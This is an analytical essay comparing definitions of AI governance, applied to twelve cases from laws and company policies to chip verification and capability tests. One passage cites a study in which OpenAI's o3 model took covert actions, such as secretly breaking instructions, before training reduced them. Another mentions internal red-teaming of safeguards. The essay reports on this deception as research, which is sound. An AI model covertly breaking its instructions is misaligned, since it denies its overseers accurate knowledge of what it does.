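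The Dialogue's topics include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides, so training people and sharing computing power in poorer countries is a central part of AI governance in this setting. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, but the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are supposed to seek "common understandings" among governments about priorities.

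China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the government released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, is broader still. It covers safety and common standards, as well as digital infrastructure, the supply of good data, the use of AI in industry and help for developing countries. Other countries would treat much of this as industrial policy. The plan also stresses respect for national sovereignty.

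India's technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Policy and regulation make up only one of their six pillars. The others include infrastructure, building skills and the institutions that will coordinate the work. One of the seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The drafters saw no need for a separate AI law at that point and preferred to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

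China and India use "AI governance" to include promoting AI as well as restraining it. This makes some sense, because a government that pays for computing power and decides which researchers may use it has made a collective decision about who gets to build AI, even if it hasn't forbidden anything. But if every data centre subsidy counts as AI governance, a country could report a great deal of governance while doing nothing about the risks.

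In the United States, by contrast, President Trump refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" in a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that existing legal definitions stay the same for now, but people who run governance programmes have a terminology problem. By November NIST (2026) was addressing a draft report to those responsible for "governing SI systems".

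Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported that Trump also brought technology executives together to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The framework is hard to classify because a government convened the companies, which suggests the public-rules definition, but the companies regulate themselves, which suggests the organisational one.

### The military exclusion

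Many official texts also leave out military AI. In the UN resolution on the panel and the Dialogue, this exclusion grew during the 2025 negotiations. In the second draft, "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement in which states promised to create the two bodies. The third draft excluded military AI from the resolution itself. The fourth draft, from July, extended the exclusion to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that wording.

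The last change probably matters most in practice because it bars the panel's 40 experts from studying military AI, even if they come to think that military competition is the main reason companies neglect safety. The resolution could have left out military AI without restricting what the panel studies.

The UN General Assembly has separate resolutions for civilian and military AI. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* covers weapons and systems that support military operations, and excludes AI "in the civilian domain". The two resolutions divide the subject by who uses a system and for what, though a hospital and an army may well use the same model.

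European rules on AI also exclude some military and national security activities. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does apply to an image-recognition system that an army shares with the police. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy doesn't cover national defence. Its parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.

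Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, in a separate UN forum on arms in Geneva. After more than a decade of talks there, they agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules. States have long disagreed about whether such rules should be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures, and Russia has resisted binding ones.

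There are decent reasons for this division. Arms control has its own experts and law, and governments guard their control over defence. In the European Union, each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The exclusion may also have helped the UN resolution to pass. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to the Assembly's official record.

A treaty on military AI would be one of the clearest cases of AI governance, yet the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance can't discuss one. Such a treaty would still fit the public-rules definition, because states would be making the rules wherever they met. The exclusion of military AI limits what particular bodies may do, but it isn't part of what "AI governance" means. The advisory body didn't treat military AI as outside AI governance either, since its 2024 report raised both autonomous weapons and "AI arms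 races".

The organisational definition does not exclude defence work. Under it, Google's managers were governing their company's use of AI when they decided to leave Project Maven, even though the customer was a defence department.

### The authority of public bodies

The best reason to reserve the term "AI governance" for public rules is that public bodies have an authority that companies lack. A debt-collection agency shouldn't decide by itself how much hardship is acceptable in pursuit of a debt. A parliament can decide that for everyone, including agencies that disagree, and voters can replace the members who got it wrong. It can also ban a practice outright, as the AI Act does with certain kinds of social scoring, however carefully a company manages the risks. A company can usually abandon a voluntary framework when following it becomes expensive.

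The UN advisory body made a related argument about who gets a say. It found that seven countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, were parties to all seven of the prominent international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were parties to none. It thought the concentration of decisions in the technology sector "cannot be justified" either. In remarks on receiving the report, the UN Secretary-General raised the same worry that a small group of countries and companies held the power of AI.

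This argument is stronger for parliaments than for the UN. Governments that never faced a free election also vote in the General Assembly, so bringing in the 118 countries would make decisions about AI more representative of states but not necessarily more democratic. An executive order has some democratic authority because voters elected the president, but no legislature debated it first. Since public rules are not always fully democratic, someone who defends the public-rules definition on democratic grounds should probably give some of them more weight than others.

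The definition works well for clear cases, since it includes both the AI Act and a military treaty, and a ministry can use it to see roughly what its job is. But it groups together people with little expertise in common, such as treaty negotiators and data centre planners.

### What firms decide for themselves

The main objection to the public-rules definition is that companies make many important decisions about AI that no public rule covers. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried that people might misuse it, and set up a process to review the social effects of earlier releases before deciding on the next. Cihon, Schuett and Baum treat this as corporate governance. The public-rules definition excludes it, although the staged release determined for a few months who could use one of the most capable language models of the time.

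Public rules can also be weaker for companies acting on their own behalf than for public authorities. The Council of Europe's convention requires states to apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state only has to address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and it may choose how.

If a definition of AI governance excludes companies' own decisions, a minister who uses it to find out how her country makes decisions about AI will get a very incomplete answer. A defender of the definition can answer that governance acts on those decisions but doesn't include them, just as a factory's filter isn't part of environmental law, even if it removes more soot than the law requires. That seems right about law, but the minister's case makes it less convincing about governance.

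The better reply is that states can regulate companies' internal procedures. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to run a risk management system. Such a law makes these procedures compulsory and lets officials check them, so both public rules and the bank's own system apply to its loan model. This also partly answers the complaint about the debt collector, because the legislature can set minimum requirements that the company's own objectives can't override.

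Government rule-making works less well when officials don't know enough to write the rule. In 2019 no legislature had considered how a company should release a language model, so OpenAI's staff had to decide for themselves. Standards can help, because people from industry help write them and public bodies can then adopt them, as India did with ISO/IEC 42001. That is a public standard about how organisations govern themselves, so it fits definitions of AI governance based on public rules as well as those based on self-governance. But adopting a standard doesn't make it compulsory, and an Indian company that follows this one still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

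## Twelve pieces of work sorted under each definition

The five definitions agree on few of the twelve pieces of work. The non-technical and influence definitions cover only work, while the others also cover its results. So that the comparison is fair, each case includes both the work and its result, such as drafting a law and the law itself. Work counts as "technical" if it mainly requires programming, engineering or mathematics. A verdict is "unclear" when it depends on something the definition leaves open.

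| Piece of work | Institutional | Non-technical | Influence | Organisational | Public-rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Law requiring safety reports from frontier developers | In | In | In | Out | In |
| 2. Developer's own safety policy | In | In | In | In | Out |
| 3. Hospital's rules for buying diagnostic AI | In | In | Out | In | Out |
| 4. Hardware that verifies where a chip is | Unclear | Out | Unclear | Out | Out |
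| 5. Tests for dangerous capabilities | Unclear | Out | In | In | Out |
| 6. Forecasts of AI progress | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Out | Out |
| 7. Documentary about AI risk | Unclear | In | Unclear | Out | Out |
| 8. Street protest | In | In | In | Out | Out |
| 9. Hardening water utilities against AI-aided attacks | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| 10. Philosophy on the moral status of AI systems | Out | In | Out | Out | Out |
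| 11. Fellowship that places experts in government | In | In | In | Out | Unclear |
| 12. Alignment paper | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |

Several of these verdicts are close, and a reasonable person could change some of them.

### A law, a company policy and a hospital's purchasing rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is an example of a reporting law. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable models). Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar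 laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Only the organisational definition excludes the law, because it treats law as something an organisation has to comply with. It would include the work a developer does to comply.

The developer's own policy gets the opposite result, since only the public-rules definition excludes it. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks. The company can revise it quickly, and three versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic also sets its own goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one from February, to build an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, who earn rewards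 for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic assessed the result itself and marked the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

SB 53 makes the verdict under the public-rules definition less obvious. It requires every large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which must cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the company's internal governance practices. A company that ignores its framework therefore breaks the law, even though it chose the thresholds itself. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check what they say. The duty to have a framework is a public rule, but the company still decides what the framework says, so "out" seems right. Someone who cares more about who enforces a rule than about who wrote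 it might prefer "unclear".

ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, is looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices already in use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, told hospitals that buy such devices to work out how they would notice a failure and who would have the authority to switch a device off. Putting those answers into a hospital's purchasing rules counts as governance under the organisational definition, because the hospital is directing its own use of AI, and under the institutional one, because the rules affect how doctors use AI.

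The influence definition excludes those rules because one hospital hardly affects how AI turns out. But persuading the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, to add a requirement would probably count as influencing a powerful actor, because many hospitals follow the commission. It has a new AI certification, and Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the commission's leaders designed the certification for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics.

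A hospital's rules may also have little to do with safety. For *HR 1 is changing how health systems buy AI*, Bruce (2026) spoke to five health-system leaders about why AI purchases must meet a much higher standard ahead of cuts in 2027 to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A rule that rejects a diagnostic tool because it costs too much is still part of the hospital's system for directing its AI. It fits the non-technical definition only if it helps AI go well, and it might not if it keeps out a good but expensive tool.

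### Chips, tests and forecasts

Governments that restrict exports of AI chips want to know where the chips end up. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, called for exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message that only that chip can sign, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

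The bill is work on a public rule. The device is engineering, so the non-technical definition excludes it. The public-rules definition treats it like the factory's filter, as a means of complying with a rule or checking compliance. The institutional definition doesn't settle whether the device counts, because it isn't a norm or an institution, but export officials may be unable to enforce their rule without it. The influence definition doesn't settle this either, because the device gives a powerful actor a new option, but building it doesn't involve advising anyone to use that option.

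Tests for dangerous capabilities are more closely connected to decisions. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a group that tests what the company's models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and tries to turn technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. This is part of working out what powerful actors should do, so it counts as governance under the influence definition. It also counts under the Turku version of the organisational definition, which covers the tools an organisation uses to keep its AI in line with its aims. NIST would classify the same tests as measuring rather than governing.

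Forecasts are the least clear case. *A summary of current work in AI governance* lists forecasting as part of the field, and says it covers both estimating key numbers and dates and reasoning qualitatively about likely developments. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* includes forecasts of hardware trends along with safety evaluations. In a well-known example from 2025, the research organisation METR found that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months, and it extended the trend into the future.

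Whether that forecast belongs under the institutional or influence definition depends on how someone uses it. A minister could use it to decide when a law has to be ready, and an investor could use it to buy shares. The forecaster's method determines whether the work is technical, since fitting a trend takes statistics but imagining how governments will react to it does not.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Markus Anderljung gave a reason why forecasts can't replace tests. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model will improve at its training task, such as predicting the next piece of text, but its specific abilities often surprise them. For example, language models did very badly at multiplying three-digit numbers until, rather suddenly, they could do it. The influence definition clearly includes the tests but not the forecasts, because a test bears on one identifiable decision,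 whether to release this model, while a forecast may bear on hundreds of decisions or none.

### A film, a protest, a philosophical argument and a fellowship

*The AI Doc*, a documentary about the promise and danger of AI, premiered at the Sundance film festival in January 2026. It clearly falls under the non-technical definition if it helps at all. Whether it falls under the institutional and influence definitions depends on what viewers do afterward, which its makers can't control. A viewer might write to her senator or just go home worried.

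In June 2025 the campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety information it had promised. The protest satisfies the influence definition, whether or not it succeeded, because it made a definite demand of a named actor. The protesters were also trying to strengthen the norm that AI companies keep their safety promises. The narrow organisational definition excludes them because they had no part in the company's own system. The wider account of corporate governance that Cihon, Schuett and Baum defend would include them.

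*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo with several colleagues, contains two kinds of work. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally in their own right. It then recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. The recommendations count under the influence definition. Its table entry covers only the philosophical argument, which is about what AI systems are like rather than how people should act.

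The Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in AI and other technologies in American federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It improves the institutions that make decisions about AI and brings experts close to powerful people, so the institutional and influence definitions both include it. It is unclear whether the public-rules definition does, because a fellow who drafts a bill on AI is helping to make a public rule, but the programme contributes only indirectly, by recruiting her.

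### Where all five definitions agree

All five definitions exclude the water utilities and the alignment paper. They differ on each of the other ten cases.

In DEF CON Franklin, a project that began in 2024, volunteer hackers help small American water utilities with basic protections such as changing default passwords. These protections make an attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI. The definitions all leave this work out. It is mostly technical and doesn't affect how anyone builds or uses AI. A small utility isn't a powerful actor in AI, and the volunteers neither manage the utility's own AI nor make a public rule about AI. Muehlhauser's version of the institutional definition is a partial exception, because it covers norms and laws that influence AI's effects on society, so it might include a law that required the same protections. The definitions could all be wrong to leave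 the work out, even though they agree.

In the alignment paper, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported training models to read and reason about a rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions, before they act. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The paper describes a way to change a model and doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The organisational definition comes closest to including it, because a company that made the method a standard step for its own models would be using it as a tool of governance.

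The agreement about water utilities, however, depends on what "technical" means. If it meant work that changes the AI system itself, then protecting a utility, verifying a chip's location and testing a model would all be non-technical. All three would move from "out" to "in" under the non-technical definition, and the five definitions would agree only on the alignment paper.

None of the twelve counts as AI governance under all five definitions, but some other work does. For example, in April 2025 the White House budget office instructed federal agencies to set up AI governance boards and manage the risks of their own high-impact AI systems. This instruction is both a public rule and part of an organisation's system for directing its own AI. The organisational and public-rules definitions can overlap only when a public body makes rules for itself in this way, or when an external rule and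 an organisation's internal system count as one piece of work.

### The two questions behind the splits

Ten cases fall under some definitions but not others, or are unclear under at least one. For seven of these (the law, the company policy, the hospital's rules, the film, the protest, the philosophical argument and the fellowship), the definitions differ over whose conduct the work changes and who is changing it. Whether the work is technical makes no difference in these seven.

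The organisational definition requires the conduct to be the organisation's own, the influence definition requires it to be a powerful actor's, and the public-rules definition requires a public body to make the rule. The non-technical definition has no requirement about conduct, so it is the only one that includes the philosophical argument.

The chip, the tests and the forecasts raise both questions. If technical work counted as AI governance, the non-technical definition would include the tests, but the public-rules definition would still exclude them because a company runs them on its own models. So the definitions don't differ on any case on the list solely because it is technical.

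A smaller difficulty is that none of the definitions limits how many steps may lie between a piece of work and the conduct it changes. It explains the unclear verdicts on the film and the fellowship, and most of the unclear verdicts on forecasts.

The totals in the table depend on which cases were chosen, so they don't measure how good a definition is. Only one case clearly fits the public-rules definition, but the list contains only one law. Adding a treaty and two statutes would raise that total.

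### The 2022 map of governance activities

*A map to navigate AI governance*, a post on the EA Forum, takes a different approach. Its authors, who drew mainly on experience in Europe, the United States and international bodies, listed seventeen activities that people in AI governance commonly carry out:

- **Research and advocacy:** research on overall strategy, applied research, policy recommendations, and advocacy and lobbying.
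- **Public bodies and standards:** lawmaking, regulations and executive guidance, standard-setting, enforcement and verification, and policy evaluation.
- **Industry as a whole:** building coalitions and building norms.
- **Inside a company:** compliance, internal coalition-building, corporate governance, public relations, quality assurance, and the management of AI development.

Three pathways connect the activities. In "hard governance", research and lobbying contribute to a law, and regulators and standards bodies then make it more specific. A company's compliance staff turn the requirements into procedures for its developers' managers, and officials later check the company's records. In "industry-wide self governance", companies form a coalition, agree on a norm or standard and apply it themselves. In "company self governance", employees or investors build support for a change until the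 leadership responds.

Six of the twelve cases have a clear place on the map. The reporting law falls under lawmaking, and the developer's safety policy falls under corporate governance. The map lists protests as a way to lobby. Capability tests fit under quality assurance, which includes stress-testing an AI product, and forecasts fit under research on strategy. Enforcement and verification includes developing software that automatically detects whether an AI system meets a technical requirement, and a chip that proves its own location is similar.

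The hospital, the water utilities, the fellowship and the alignment paper have no clear place on the map. The film fits partly, because the map includes a campaign group's video against autonomous weapons under advocacy but has no category for independent film-makers. The philosophical argument also fits partly, because the map's category of research on strategy covers the values that ideal governance should serve.

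The map therefore doesn't treat technical work as a separate issue. A test counts if it is a step towards changing what developers do. The hospital is missing because it buys AI, and all three pathways end with the people who build it. Of the five definitions, the influence definition matches the map best, with the same clear result in seven of the twelve cases. That makes sense, since both focus on what a fairly small number of actors do.

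The map leaves out five areas that its authors said they understood too little or found too specific to describe: military and national security, supply chains and trade, non-binding cooperation among states, academic research, and activity outside the law, such as agreements among hackers. Export controls on chips fall mostly under supply chains and trade, so the map covers the location check but not the trade policy behind it.

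The commenter who suggested adding artists, film-makers and musicians also asked about journalists. The map included companies' public relations teams but not the journalists those teams try to influence, who have their own aims and can set the agenda for policymakers. One of the map's authors said these were good points and that the map also omitted educators, professional associations of AI developers and religious groups.

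The author gave two reasons for leaving them all out. First, the author hadn't seen them influence AI governance much. The Cambridge Analytica scandal and Frances Haugen's leaks about Facebook had changed minds about AI policy only because lobbyists, think tanks and advisers kept using them as arguments. Many policymakers had concluded that the problem was Facebook rather than AI. Second, indirect influence can backfire. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book about dangerous cars, set off the American consumer movement, but the author thought it also provoked a business campaign that has distorted American policymaking ever since.

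Neither reason is a strong basis for deciding what counts as AI governance. If lobbyists kept using the journalists' stories, the journalists were an early step in the pathway, much like the strategy researchers, whose work only occasionally informs later steps, according to the map. The risk of backfiring is a good reason to be careful about funding a film, which seems to be what the author had in mind. But laws can backfire too, and they still count as AI governance. *Advanced AI Governance* includes the public, civil society and the media among its potential key actors.

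The author considered including field-building and grantmaking, but thought this would stretch the term "AI governance" beyond how people outside effective altruism traditionally use it. Funders inside the movement have used it more broadly. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* lists scholarships, career advice and professional networks among the things a governance grant might support. The Horizon Fellowship would fit easily in that list, even though it has no clear place on the map.

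A second commenter suggested adding what governments do besides enforcing rules, such as hiring people, funding research and buying technology. The author added these as examples under existing activities. With that change, the map covers a health ministry's rules for buying diagnostic AI, but still not a private hospital's identical rules.

The 80,000 Hours careers menu has a narrower category of AI governance than the map does. It lists "AI governance and policy" as one path, with separate paths for AI hardware, field-building, advocacy, research on overall strategy and journalism. Under this menu, the chip designer, the protest organiser and the person who runs the fellowship all work outside AI governance. But a careers menu only has to help people choose what to train for, and a chip designer needs different training from a lobbyist even if both want the same export rule to work.

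## Whether technical work belongs to AI governance

In the 2022 EA Forum post *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, a writer using the name Mau observed that people who want AI to go well often think they must choose between technical work on alignment and non-technical work on governance. The non-technical definition implies the same choice. Mau argued that this usual picture of the field leaves out technical work in AI governance, such as the chip designer's.

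To belong to Mau's category, work must be technical or draw heavily on technical expertise. It must also help mainly by making governance measures more likely to succeed, rather than by solving technical safety problems or building up the community that works on them.

### Enforcement, security, forecasts and standards

Much of Mau's list is about enforcement. Governments are more likely to accept limits on AI if they can catch violators without exposing commercial or military secrets, and somebody has to build the equipment to do that. A device on a data centre's network switches could detect an unusually large training run. An agency could use a counter on each chip to measure how much computing a company does. Programmers could write software that audits models or searches satellite images for secret data centres, and experts in heat and electromagnetism could look for traces of hidden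 chips. Mau called the hardware ideas speculative, but pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency also relies on a wide range of equipment to check that countries follow the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

The list also includes information security. A developer who expects thieves to copy and deploy its model may rush to deploy it first, with little testing. Security matters inside a regulator too, because companies will share more information with a regulator they trust not to leak it. Forecasters can help decide how large a training run must be before a rule applies to it. People who write technical standards can turn a safety method into a specification precise enough for a law to refer to.

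One expert estimated at the time that the equivalent of only about 8 to 15 full-time people did such work with a focus on large-scale risks. The post later became a reading in AI Safety Fundamentals' governance course. Mau also added work that the original had missed or played down, including model evaluations and "AI control", which means overseeing and constraining AI systems that may not be trustworthy. AI control is very close to safety research, so including it raises the question of where the category ends.

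Readers of the post mostly agreed with it, but two gave useful warnings. One pointed out that arms control agreements have often depended on new ways to monitor them, such as the sensors at missile factories under the American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the same reader said engineers had held up negotiations on a nuclear test ban because they wanted better monitoring than the governments needed, which let the treaty's opponents argue that its guarantees were too weak. The other reader, a software engineer who had moved into policy, thought the post neglected who would use these tools. That seems right, because a switch that can turn off unauthorised chips gives a lot of power to whoever authorises them.

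### Three functions of technical AI governance

Reuel and Bucknall (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define the category as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". A journal published their paper, which they wrote with many co-authors, in April 2025. They distinguish three ways in which technical work can support governance:

- It can **identify** where someone needs to act, for example by tracking how fast models are improving.
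- It can **inform** a decision between options whose merits depend on technical details.
- It can **enhance** an action that people have already chosen, by giving them the means to carry it out or enforce it.

Watermarking shows why officials need technical information. A watermark is a hidden, machine-readable signal in an AI system's output that lets other people recognise the output as AI-generated. In a 2025 talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall recalled that policymakers had been very keen on the idea although nobody was sure that watermarks could survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Text is especially difficult to watermark because a person can reword it. An engineer who explains this to a minister may prevent a useless law without building anything.

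Reuel and Bucknall sort the open problems into a grid of targets and capacities. The targets are things people might want to govern: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The capacities are things people need to be able to do. Four of them apply to every target: assessing it, getting access to it, verifying claims about it and keeping it secure. Two more apply across the whole grid: turning policy aims into technical specifications, and monitoring the AI industry as a whole.

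Each combination of a capacity and a target has its own problems. Verification of data includes checking whether a developer trained a model on the dataset it names, and verification of deployment includes detecting AI-generated content, which watermarks are meant to make possible.

### Verifying the size of a training run

One of these combinations, verification applied to computing power, can involve a lot of work. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The developer must then notify the European Commission and comply with extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks.

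Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which can do 10^15 operations per second. The chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so they average 40 per cent of their top speed. The run lasts 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The total is

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^25,

which is just over the threshold. If the chips had averaged 35 per cent, the total would have been about 9.1 × 10^24, and the presumption wouldn't apply.

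A developer who wanted to avoid the extra duties could therefore report 35 per cent instead of 40. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but she can't see how busy they were last month or whether they were training one model or several. If the developer splits the run between two cloud companies, each sees only about 5 × 10^24 operations and has no reason to report anything.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, compared official documents from the EU, the United States and China with what engineers could do. They concluded that developers could comply with a requirement to report large training runs, but officials would struggle to enforce it because no method existed for verifying whether someone was training a large model. They mentioned chips that count and report their own operations as a possible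 solution.

Even an honest developer needs to know which operations count towards the threshold. Before the main training run, it may have used another model to generate training data, abandoned two failed attempts and run thousands of safety tests. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that such ambiguities could create loopholes, and proposes seven principles for accounting standards. The standards should be hard to game, work the same way across companies and countries, and not discourage developers from reducing risks. If safety tests counted, for example, a developer could stay below the threshold by testing less.

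Engineers can't settle these questions alone. In Bucknall's account, they might propose several ways of counting to policymakers, who notice that one would cover far more models than they intended. The policymakers explain that they want to cover only a handful, and the engineers try again. Both groups would have shaped the resulting rule, and it would be quite hard to separate their contributions.

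American export controls show what can happen when the details are wrong. In its 2026 review of careers in technical governance, 80,000 Hours says that the first restrictions on AI chips, in October 2022, depended on a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same design but one specification lowered to just below the limit. This is another case of what Maas calls governance misspecification. There was also plenty of political will. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a different loophole, which let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud.

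The review describes technical people working at every stage of policy, from proposing ideas to judging whether a rule is enforceable to building the audits and tests that put it into practice. They work for auditors, think tanks, governments and AI companies. Technical skills are so scarce in policy that employers often value even a bachelor's degree in computer science highly. Explaining technical matters clearly to non-experts often matters more than working at the research frontier.

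### Steinhardt's argument about measurement and cost

In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (18 February 2026), Jacob Steinhardt makes a stronger claim for technical work, that it brings governance about. Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley and heads Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. He thinks that technical work inside AI companies does little to change the commercial pressures on them, and that engineers who go into politics give up their main advantage to compete with experienced political operators. He recommends that engineers build technology that changes what people can observe and how much good behaviour costs.

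His examples of measurement come mostly from the environment. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. Observers could then trace a leak to its operator, and operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. Steinhardt also credits the imaging with leading the EU to set standards for imported fossil fuels. American regulators could set fuel-economy standards for cars only once they had the chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates road resistance so that every car takes the same test.

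Pasteurisation is his clearest example of falling costs. Subsidised milk depots first proved there was a market for safe milk. Commercial investment then made safe milk cheaper, and it became the norm. Mandatory standards have since greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks.

Steinhardt thinks AI lacks much of this equipment. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models with standardised tools, but without evaluations that others can reproduce, developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. Good evaluations are also expensive, and METR often spends months of staff time on a single set. Steinhardt wants to make them cheap enough for everyone to use, and to let auditors examine a model inside a secure system that keeps them from copying it.

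These cases make it very plausible that some rules are not possible until a measuring device exists. They are weaker evidence that measurement leads to governance, because Steinhardt chose cases in which governance followed. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Steinhardt believes that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI and that missing tools are now a bottleneck. He may be right, but he runs an organisation that builds such tools, and his post ends by inviting readers to join it or others like it.

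The cases also differ in what the technology did. The dynamometer made a rule enforceable, while cheap pasteurisation made one affordable. Cheap solar power, another of Steinhardt's examples, reduced emissions by making clean energy better value, which reduced the need for rules. One LessWrong reader hoped that markets would similarly reward at least some AI safety, even if the politics went badly. That would be a good outcome, but it would mean managing without much governance.

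Steinhardt's definition of governance as "the constraints, incentives, and oversight that govern how AI is developed" covers all of these cases. Cheaper solar panels change incentives, and cheaper safe AI would count as governance for the same reason. Rosenau's condition that governance requires intention excludes the fall in price but includes a government's decision to subsidise the panels.

### Part of governance or an input to it

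On one view, technical work is part of governance. Black treats gathering information as part of regulation, so an official who checks how many operations a training run took is regulating, even if she uses a computer program to do it. The people who decide what to count are even more clearly involved, since their choice determines which companies have to comply.

Others would call technical work an input to governance. A dynamometer can help test whether a car meets a fuel-economy standard, but it isn't the standard, and a racing team can use the same machine to tune its engines. There is also a political reason to distinguish the tool from the decision. Reuel, Soder and colleagues reject the idea that technology can solve the problems of AI by itself, because governing AI involves choices about values. They point out that there is no universally accepted way to implement fairness in an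 AI system. An engineer can measure how differently a hiring system treats men and women, but that doesn't settle how much difference the law should allow. If people call the engineer's work "governance", they may forget that somebody else still has to make that choice.

Bucknall gave both answers in his 2024 talk, also called *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. He described technical governance as "merely one component" of a full portfolio, and then as "strictly in service of" political and other solutions. The two statements are compatible if "governance" means the work in the first and the existing rules and institutions in the second. Someone who builds a counter for chips works in AI governance, but the counter is not itself a law, norm or institution. Similarly, a lobbyist clearly works in the field, although her briefing paper isn't an institution either.

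We can't identify which technical work belongs to AI governance just from the fact that governance depends on it. Practically all governance also depends on electricity, but power station engineers don't work in AI governance.

### Purpose instead of skill

A third answer is to classify work by its purpose rather than the skills it requires. Technical work counts as AI governance if it does good mainly by helping people make, choose or carry out collective decisions about AI. This is Mau's second condition, and it also fits the three functions that Reuel and Bucknall describe. Power stations don't count because their benefits don't come mainly from decisions about AI.

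Judging by skill instead gives some odd results. Someone might spend the morning writing a program to estimate training runs and the afternoon explaining her estimates to a senator's staff. If technical work doesn't count, only her afternoon's work is AI governance. Such mixed jobs are common. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that some technical governance roles involve more talking and writing about technical subjects than building things.

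Skill matters to anyone who organises training, since technical work takes an education that a diplomat probably doesn't have. But a field can contain several professions. Public health includes statisticians, nurses and lawyers, and people don't usually exclude the statisticians for doing mathematical work.

### The case of capability evaluations

Capability evaluations are a harder case because the same test can serve different purposes. For example, a test might measure whether a model can help someone with little training produce a dangerous virus. An alignment researcher might use it to find out whether a new method has removed the dangerous knowledge. A company might use it to decide whether to release the model, and a government institute might use it to check what the company reported.

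If all technical work is excluded, none of these uses is governance, which can't be right when a government runs the test to enforce a law. If all evaluations are governance, so is the alignment researcher's test, even though she may be the only person who ever sees the result. Treating every evaluation as an input to governance avoids both mistakes, but only by leaving out the government's testers as well. That is awkward because checking compliance is one of the most ordinary things a regulator does.

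Under the purpose test, the company's and the government's uses count as AI governance, while the researcher's private check counts as alignment. The obvious objection is that all three run the same technical test, so the distinction depends only on their intentions.

But purpose usually affects how people design an evaluation. The alignment researcher, who compares two versions of her own model on her own machines, can use a test that gives other people slightly different scores, as long as it reliably shows her which version is safer. A regulator who compares two companies needs a test whose results don't depend on where it is run. Bucknall mentions that results can change with the model version, the hardware and the software, and that repeating a test often enough to be confident in the result makes it more expensive. The regulator also has to set a pass mark and expect companies to prepare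 for the test. A researcher who studies only her own model could ignore most of these problems.

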